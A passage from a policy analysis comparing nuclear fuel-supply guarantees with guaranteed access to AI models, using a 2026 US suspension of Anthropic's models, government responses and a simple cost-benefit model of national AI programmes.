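Chips last longer, though Belfield calls the most advanced ones "hard to stockpile" because new generations overtake them within years or even months. Belfield sees this as an advantage, since a country that broke the rules would soon fall behind without new deliveries. But it also makes a reserve of chips less reassuring to a country worried about a cutoff. Old chips can still run new models, and as the cost of running models falls, a fixed number of chips can do more each year. A reserve of chips and open-weight models might be the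 most durable guarantee available to a state that can accept being some months behind.

### What a supplier can take back

Once LEU has reached the buyer, the supplier cannot take it back without the buyer's consent. Each delivery therefore protects the buyer from pressure over that fuel for a year or more. A state that uses a hosted model has no such protection. Dennis and colleagues warn that a state might come to rely on foreign models for public services and then face a threat to revoke access unless it adopted certain policies. In the rule set out earlier, a promise of hosted access lowers p, the chance of a cutoff, only as far as the buyer trusts the supplier from day to day.

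Weights have the opposite problem, because the supplier cannot recall them. A reactor uses up its fuel, so even a buyer that has broken its promises must eventually come back for more. Weights don't run out with use, and their holder can copy them for others. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme would let a state leave the agreement and keep the computing power and weights it had received.

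Technology could give suppliers continuing control over chips they have delivered, more like the control they have over a hosted service. Belfield describes a co-processor that needs a regularly renewed certificate, without which the chip slows down or stops. This would deter smuggling, but it would also let the supplier switch off chips that a government had bought as insurance. Buyers distrusted nuclear suppliers even though those suppliers never had that much control. Letting a group of states issue the certificates, instead of the seller alone, would reduce the problem, though not for a state that had quarrelled with most of the group.

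### No line at 20%

Inspectors can measure how much uranium-235 a sample contains, and the 20% line between LEU and HEU is fixed, though it is partly a convention. Making a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes as much separative work today as it did in 1970.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor it above 10²². According to Gomes, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Belfield calls 10²⁶ the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. The highest of these thresholds is 10,000 times the lowest, although they serve different purposes.

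What these limits allow would change over time, because better algorithms and data let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at their ceiling could become much more capable before any agreement took effect, and they would allow the thresholds to be changed later. A government that signed such a promise would therefore not know how much it was giving up, or whether the limit would become stricter. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a state that promised to stay below the ceiling could already download a model that exceeded it.

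The purpose of a reserve can't be determined from its equipment either. The 4,800 H100 chips that $150 million would buy can each do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the chips would together pass the proposed ceiling in about six days. In four months they could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, for which Belfield gives a figure of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A reserve meant only for running other people's models would therefore be large enough to train a substantial one. The fuel bank doesn't have this problem, because its LEU can't be enriched further without separate equipment.

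Checking for secret training would mean keeping track of the chips. Scher and colleagues would ban more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Belfield argues that the largest training runs are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and equipment, and that the chip industry is more concentrated than the nuclear one, with only one to three companies at many steps. But smaller clusters are easier to conceal. Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which is about as many chips as in the example.

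Even a perfect limit on training would not prevent misuse. Low-enriched uranium does no harm in a power reactor, so the fuel bank can require the buyer to use it there. A state could use a guaranteed AI model as the supplier intended, by sending it requests, and still ask for help with a cyberattack. The guarantor would have to restrict what the state asks for as well as what it trains, so someone would have to check the requests.

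### Is the nuclear comparison worth making?

Some critics think these differences make nuclear history a poor guide. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the analogy and collects the main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI software is hard to detect, private companies do most of the development, progress is fast and unpredictable, and governments disagree about the dangers in a way they did not after Hiroshima. Researchers who favour controls on chips also concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

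Belfield answers three criticisms of an IAEA for AI. First, tests of new models can produce evidence that might lead governments to agree about the risks. Second, training a model takes huge and visible data centres, even though the trained model may be intangible. Third, the IAEA is a success according to most assessments. The second answer is the strongest, but it applies to training frontier models, not to using existing ones.

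Hatz gives the critics a different reply, arguing that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases are not closely alike. It can supply concepts, show what is unlikely to work, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. On this view, we learn something even from finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. These points are right, but if similarities and differences both count in the comparison's favour, nothing could show that it is unhelpful. A stricter test is whether nuclear history reveals problems that a designer would otherwise miss. The history of supply guarantees does, since someone drafting an AI escrow might easily forget the fabrication gap, the flags or the railway through Russia, and each has a close counterpart in AI.

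Of the critics' objections, the one about the role of private companies matters most for a guarantee. In the 1960s the US government owned the enrichment plants and could promise their output. Today it could promise not to block an AI company's exports, as Britain does for enriched uranium, but it could not promise that the company would keep a model in service or sell it at an affordable price. The developer would therefore have to sign an AI guarantee along with the government.

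Nuclear history also suggests how recipients might react. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Belfield admits that a chip agreement could draw the same complaint of inequality as the NPT, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as the countries likely to resent it.

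## Would guaranteed access to AI weaken demand for national AI programmes?

AI has no equivalent of the fuel bank yet. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to bar foreigners from its two most advanced models, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone until 1 July. In the decision rule set out earlier, the order gave every government that used American models a reason to raise p, its estimate of the chance of a cutoff. A guarantee is meant to lower p. If states build national AI programmes mainly as insurance against a cutoff, we would expect them to have started spending more on these programmes after June.

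### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. The company could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its other models stayed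 available. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips.

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and says they could find the same flaws, though the company had an interest in that result. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique.

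Allies had asked for exemptions in the meantime. Britain lobbied the White House over the first weekend, but *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that an unnamed source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance". No exemption followed. At the G7 summit in France a few days later, leaders discussed access for "trusted partners" with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* reports that these could have been countries or companies. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron also took the idea to the heads of the AI companies. This was the closest that governments came to asking for a guarantee.

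American customers came first when access returned. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, while Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its foreign Glasswing partners. Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on 1 July. The Atomic Energy Commission also put American customers first when it ran short of enrichment capacity in 1974, but that suspension affected deliveries at least four years away, while the suspension of Anthropic's models took effect the same evening.

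Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). On 2 July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) still described the administration as blocking allies from the most powerful models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called American control of frontier AI volatile the same day. Two policy changes in three weeks make the United States harder for buyers to plan around than a consistently strict supplier would be.

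### What governments did next

Politicians reacted at once. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that countries would be wrong to accept the situation rather than "build out and diversify" (Fortune, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" (Brookings, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*). In the trade press, Saran argued that Britain cannot rely on its allies and should do more to build a full set of AI technology at home (*US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, 2026).

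Decisions are harder to find than statements. These are the main ones that governments took, or reportedly began to work on, after the order:

| Government | What it did after 12 June | Public money | Where the decision came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Joined Pax Silica, late June | Not a spending decision | It was preparing to join before the cutoff |
| India | Began work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control | No budget reported | Reported as a response to the cutoff |
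| European Union | Invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", 30 July | Up to €10 billion | Investment programme of February 2025 |
| Canada | Committed to buy a stake in the AI company Cohere, 29 October | Up to C$1.6 billion | Plan to buy such stakes, 4 June |

The Canadian investment in Cohere looks most like a response to the June cutoff. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere* (2026) describes it as a commercial investment alongside private companies, and Carney announced it as European Union leaders arrived for a summit (Karadeglija, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*, 2026). But the government had already said it would buy stakes in promising AI firms, in a plan reported eight days before the cutoff (Bloomberg Government, *Canada to Provide Funding, Buy Equity Stakes in AI Startups*, 2026). Cohere and the German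 company Aleph Alpha had announced their merger even earlier, in April (Hemmadi, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge in sovereign AI push*, 2026), and they signed the agreement in September (Potter, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, 2026).

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, gave an industrial reason for the purchase, saying that equity stakes were part of a strategy to stop Canada's leading AI firms from leaving (Soltys, 2026, *Why Canada invested in Cohere*). The deal accordingly came with a promise that Cohere would stay Canadian (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*). Events in June may have made the sum easier to defend in Ottawa, but a government worried only about supply would have had little reason to care where Cohere had its headquarters, as long as the company's models kept running in Canada.

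The European tender is for gigafactories, which are very large computing centres. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the public commitment fell in the 18 months after the programme's launch. The original ambition was €20 billion. The tender offers at most €10 billion of public money, about half of it from Brussels, and is meant to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. European finance ministries did not raise the public figure after the cutoff.

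The EU also moved closer to its supplier. Euronews (2026) reports that the order came just as Brussels was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals. The EU still joined about two weeks later. It may have done so to stay on good terms with Washington, which is also a kind of insurance and much cheaper than training a model.

India's entry is the only one in the table that seems to begin with the cutoff. According to The Free Press Journal's *Govt to double down on indigenous AI infra development*, the government asked its policy institute, Niti Aayog, to find gaps in the country's AI strategy and recommend how to fill them. This request for advice may not lead to a budget.

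Other national programmes that now look like responses to the June cutoff were already running. South Korea's national project produced four notable models in the first half of 2026. Japan has Noetra, a consortium with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and factories, but Brookings' account does not connect it with the cutoff. The earlier Brookings article, published in response to the cutoff, counted about 135 publicly funded national projects in 46 countries, so most of those projects must have begun before the cutoff.

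So June changed what governments said far more than what they bought. This is some evidence that p does not drive most national AI programmes, and if a sudden rise in p changed few budgets, lowering it with a guarantee might not change many either. But five months is a short time for a government to design a programme and find the money. Users also lost little, because they could still use Anthropic's older models or a competitor's. The history of enrichment is another reason to wait before drawing a conclusion, since the American suspension of 1974 probably mattered most to states that were still undecided.

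### Build, import, trade or download

The proposals for dealing with a cutoff differ largely over how much loss it would cause. A reactor without fuel produces no electricity, but an office that lost Fable 5 in June could use the next best model, so its loss was the difference between the two. In the decision rule, L, the loss from a cutoff, therefore depends on how far the best remaining model is behind the one that was cut off.

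People who expect that gap to be wide and cutoffs to be likely have the strongest reason to want a shared frontier model. The usual precedent is Airbus, which European countries used to compete with the dominant aircraft makers. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes growing interest in such a project but calls it aspirational, and does not expect the EU to become a frontier leader. A Brookings proposal would pool some large training runs, computing power and data among Europe, Japan, South Korea and others. It would focus on AI for industry and critical infrastructure, where customers care who controls the system, rather than try to match the United States. Even this would take several hundred billion dollars over several years. By comparison, five American companies alone may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026,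 much of it on AI.

A shared model might not remove dependence on other countries, either. Noetra plans to train on about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, which leaves it exposed to American export law. Brazil has a similar dependence at Resende, where its own centrifuges probably enrich uranium that Russia has converted. The partners in a shared model would also have to trust whichever country hosted the computers, and European governments already compete to be the host. Iran held an indirect share in Eurodif but received no uranium from it once France objected.

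Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues that middle powers should buy frontier AI and stop hoping to build it. Written before the June cutoff, it suggests how they could handle three problems with suppliers. If suppliers raise prices or offer a worse service, customers can use software that works with any model. If suppliers ration access when computing power is short, customers can buy from data centres in several countries, and perhaps build some of their own. If suppliers cut a customer off entirely, the paper recommends secure national data centres for the most sensitive uses and a weaker model from a friendly developer as a fallback. The French company Mistral could provide that fallback for European allies as a group.

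Leicht assumes that p is low, because a cutoff would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business, and that full independence would be enormously expensive. The events of June count against the first assumption, since Washington cut off every ally over a disputed flaw in one product and reversed itself within three weeks. The same government also restricted OpenAI, so buying from several suppliers offers limited protection if all of them are American. But nothing in those events weakens his argument about cost, and the fallback he recommends would have been adequate for those 19 days.

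He also warns that a government with a few hundred million invested in a national champion may keep believing it will catch up, and may push its ministries and companies to use an inferior product. A small programme meant as a fallback could then leave the country with worse AI in every year that its foreign supply is not cut off.

Chatham House suggests that a country could also lower p by becoming hard to do without. A country that leads in one part of the AI supply chain could trade that strength for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. The Netherlands, for example, has ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. The United Arab Emirates has traded capital, energy and its location for a place in Stargate, an American data centre project, much as it once gave up enrichment for access to American reactors. This assumes that a supplier will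 not cut off a partner it needs. The June order made no exception for the Dutch or the Emiratis, although neither seems to have had a contract that forbade cutting them off. Brookings is also wary of using such strengths as leverage, because Washington could retaliate by restricting chips or cloud services.

The cheapest option is to rely on open-weight models. A government can keep running a model it has downloaded whatever the developer or its government decides, so p for that version is practically zero. The model may still lag behind the frontier, and people who favour this option assume that the gap will stay small. Brookings observes that Chinese open-weight models come close to the frontier at very low cost, which weakens the commercial case for paying to build another general-purpose model. Leicht considers them about a generation behind and doubts that China will keep releasing them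 once other countries depend on them.

China is nevertheless a second supplier that Washington cannot cut off, much as Russia is for a country that has quarrelled with Western sellers of enriched uranium. China may not keep sharing its models so freely, because it proposed export controls on AI in October 2026. Copies already downloaded would keep working, but controls could give China a legal means to withhold later models.

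### Three invented states

The rule that a state builds when p × L + V exceeds C shows which governments a guarantee could influence. In an invented example, three states would each lose $30 billion (L) in a cutoff and could avoid that loss with a national programme costing $10 billion (C). Each puts the chance of a cutoff (p) at 30%, which a guarantee would lower to 10%. The states differ only in V, the value of a programme apart from security of supply.

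| What the state mainly wants | V | Value of building without a guarantee | Value of building with a guarantee | Does it build, at a cost of $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against a cutoff | $2 billion | $11 billion | $5 billion | Only without a guarantee |
| An AI industry | $8 billion | $17 billion | $11 billion | Yes, either way |
| Military and intelligence capability | $15 billion | $24 billion | $18 billion | Yes, either way |

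The guarantee changes the choice of the state that fears only a cutoff. Even a modest guarantee would be enough, since it would only have to bring p below about 27%.

The state that wants an industry is harder to dissuade. It would stop building only if the guarantee lowered p to less than 7%, which would require it to trust the guarantor almost completely. It might be better to offer more than access. If the supplier also built data centres in the country or reserved computing power for local firms, the state might get $3 billion worth of the industry it wants without a model of its own. V would then fall to $5 billion and building would be worth $8 billion, so the state would not go ahead. On Solomon's account, Canada wanted an industry, and secure access to American models would not have given it what it was paying for.

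A guarantee of supply cannot stop a state that wants military and intelligence capability from building its own AI, because V alone exceeds the cost. Guaranteed access could still meet some security needs, such as defence against cyberattacks, which was part of the reason governments at the G7 wanted advanced models. It would not suit secret or offensive work, because the developer of a hosted model can see the requests and set the rules. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has been fighting in court to stop even the US Department of War from using its models for "all lawful purposes", and a foreign army could hardly expect more freedom. Brazil's navy had a similar reason to enrich its own uranium, because the IAEA bank's fuel is only for power stations.

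Open-weight models can weaken the case for a national programme just as a guarantee can. Suppose a free model would make up two thirds of the loss in a cutoff. A national programme would then protect only the remaining $10 billion. At a 30% chance of a cutoff, that protection would be worth $3 billion, the same as with the guarantee. The state that fears only a cutoff would not build a programme in either case. If it also accepted a guarantee, the guarantor might take credit for a result that open-weight models had produced, just as a fuel bank could take credit for the effect of a competitive market.

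The example favours national programmes in one respect, because uranium from a national enrichment plant is as good as imported uranium, whereas a national model would probably be well behind the frontier. If the national model were no better than the free alternative, building it would not make the state's supply more secure. A government that built it anyway would presumably have another motive.

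### What would make a guarantee believable?

The result in the example depends on how far the guarantee lowers p, and governments that remember June 2026 will not rely on a supplier's word alone. There are several ways to make a promise more credible, and the nuclear record is a guide to how well each might work.

#### Several guarantors

Ukraine coped with losing Russian nuclear fuel because it already had Western suppliers. But having several suppliers helps only if a single dispute cannot make them all unavailable.

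American AI developers would fail that test, since they are all subject to one government. A convincing group of guarantors would have to include a country outside American control, and China is currently the only one with models near the frontier. Chatham House recommends that governments set money aside and agree terms with alternative suppliers in advance, so that they can switch quickly. For an ally of the United States, agreeing such terms with China could provoke the very dispute with Washington that they were meant to protect against.

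The United States may not let buyers of American AI also join competing projects. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, warning that countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The likely target is an AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July. Kazakhstan, which hosts the IAEA's fuel bank, has joined both. The letter may never be sent, but its wording could also cover a purely European and Asian project. The restriction resembles the exclusivity clause that India accepted for Tarapur.

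#### Assets outside the supplier's reach

The best feature of the bank in Kazakhstan is that the IAEA owns the uranium, whereas Russia owns the Angarsk reserve until delivery. In June Anthropic could disable its models within hours because it controls access to them. A government running a downloaded model on its own chips would not have been affected. Brookings suggests that middle powers build joint stocks of advanced chips, keep their software portable, and maintain open-weight models as a fallback.

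Putting a closed model in escrow abroad, as described earlier, would be less secure than it sounds. American rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, so Washington could probably claim authority over a copy of an American model too. The escrow agent would then have to choose between honouring its contract and obeying American law. The US government could prevent this conflict by licensing the release in advance, as Russia did for deliveries from Angarsk. Even then, the supplier might keep some leverage, as Russia does over the railway out of Kazakhstan, because a national data centre would still need spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips.

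#### Automatic triggers

The IAEA's Director General can release fuel without a vote like the one that nearly stopped a delivery to Tarapur, but someone still has to decide whether a cutoff was political.

Under the rule suggested earlier, a guarantee would apply when a developer cuts off foreign customers but keeps serving customers at home. This rule would have worked poorly in June. The government's order was aimed only at foreigners, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not tell foreign and domestic customers apart. Foreign users of Fable 5 would therefore have had no claim at any point in the 19 days, and foreign users of Mythos 5 would have had one only from 26 June, when American organisations got the model back. The guarantee should also apply whenever a government order treats foreigners differently, whatever the company does to comply.

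Washington's stated security reason poses a harder problem. A guarantee that excludes withdrawals for safety would not have applied in June, but one without that exclusion could force a developer to keep a dangerous model running. The parties could ask an independent body to decide within a day or two whether the danger was real and whether it was greater for foreign users than for American ones. That body could build on existing work, since Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. But it would need the power to reject a government's explanation, and governments rarely agree to that on questions of national security.

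#### Penalties for breach

Penalties are the weakest part of the nuclear guarantees. No court could enforce the British or the Russian promise, and Iran's dispute with France over Eurodif took about 12 years to settle.

A deposit in a neutral country could pay out faster. In the invented example, a state that fears only a cutoff would decide not to build if it expected $4 billion in compensation. Its net loss would fall to $26 billion, and with p still at 30%, building would be worth $9.8 billion, just under the cost. The guarantee would work even if it didn't make a cutoff less likely, though it might, since the supplier would lose the deposit. But the supplier's government would have to give up control of the money for every country it covered, and no supplier of enriched uranium has done anything similar.

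Trading national strengths for access is closer to what governments do. If the Netherlands could respond to a cutoff by delaying shipments of chipmaking machines, it would not need a court to enforce its access. But it would be threatening a much larger country that it also relies on for defence. India had a similar threat at Tarapur, because an American refusal to deliver fuel might have released India from its promises about the fuel it already had from the United States, but the deliveries eventually stopped anyway.

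None of these measures alone would have been enough for Iran in 2026 or India in 1980. Together they might satisfy a state that has no other reason to build, but under the invented figures such a state is also the easiest to persuade.

### Could access strengthen national programmes?

Access could also be a step towards a national programme, although the discussion so far has treated it as a substitute for one. Engineers who use advanced models every day learn how to adapt and test them, and companies develop products that depend on AI. The government then has both the skilled workers and the customers for a national model.

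Canada seems to expect AI use and its national AI programme to grow together. Its plan of 4 June includes stakes in AI firms and a target of raising the share of Canadian businesses using AI from 12% in 2025 to 60% by 2034. Chatham House advises even countries that align with a superpower to keep enough technical skill at home to evaluate foreign systems and leave if the terms get worse. Those skills would also be useful for building a model.

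Access also makes a rival model cheaper to train, because a developer can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. Leicht says that national champions such as Mistral and Cohere keep up partly by distilling frontier models. An AI supplier could forbid distillation, much as the IAEA's bank forbids further enrichment of its uranium, but the supplier would have to distinguish customers collecting training data from those who simply ask many questions.

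In the invented example, this effect could cancel the guarantee's benefit. Suppose that after several years of secure access, the state that feared only a cutoff can build a model for $7 billion instead of $10 billion, and its new AI companies have raised V from $2 billion to $5 billion. Even with the guarantee in place, building is now worth $8 billion, so the state that the guarantee had dissuaded would start a programme.

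The nuclear record only modestly supports this worry. Sweden worked on centrifuges even after choosing cheap American fuel, but Miller found no clear evidence that power reactors lead to weapons programmes, and reactors made their owners more dependent on foreign suppliers.

Something similar could happen with AI. The better the imported models are, the fewer customers a weaker national model will find, and a government will struggle to justify spending billions on a model its own ministries would rather not use. Local companies would have more reason to build services on foreign models than to compete with them. Guaranteed access might then increase the number of national AI programmes while reducing the number that try to train a frontier model. A supplier could accept that if it was worried about more countries racing to build the most powerful systems, but might not if it wanted to keep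 its customers dependent.
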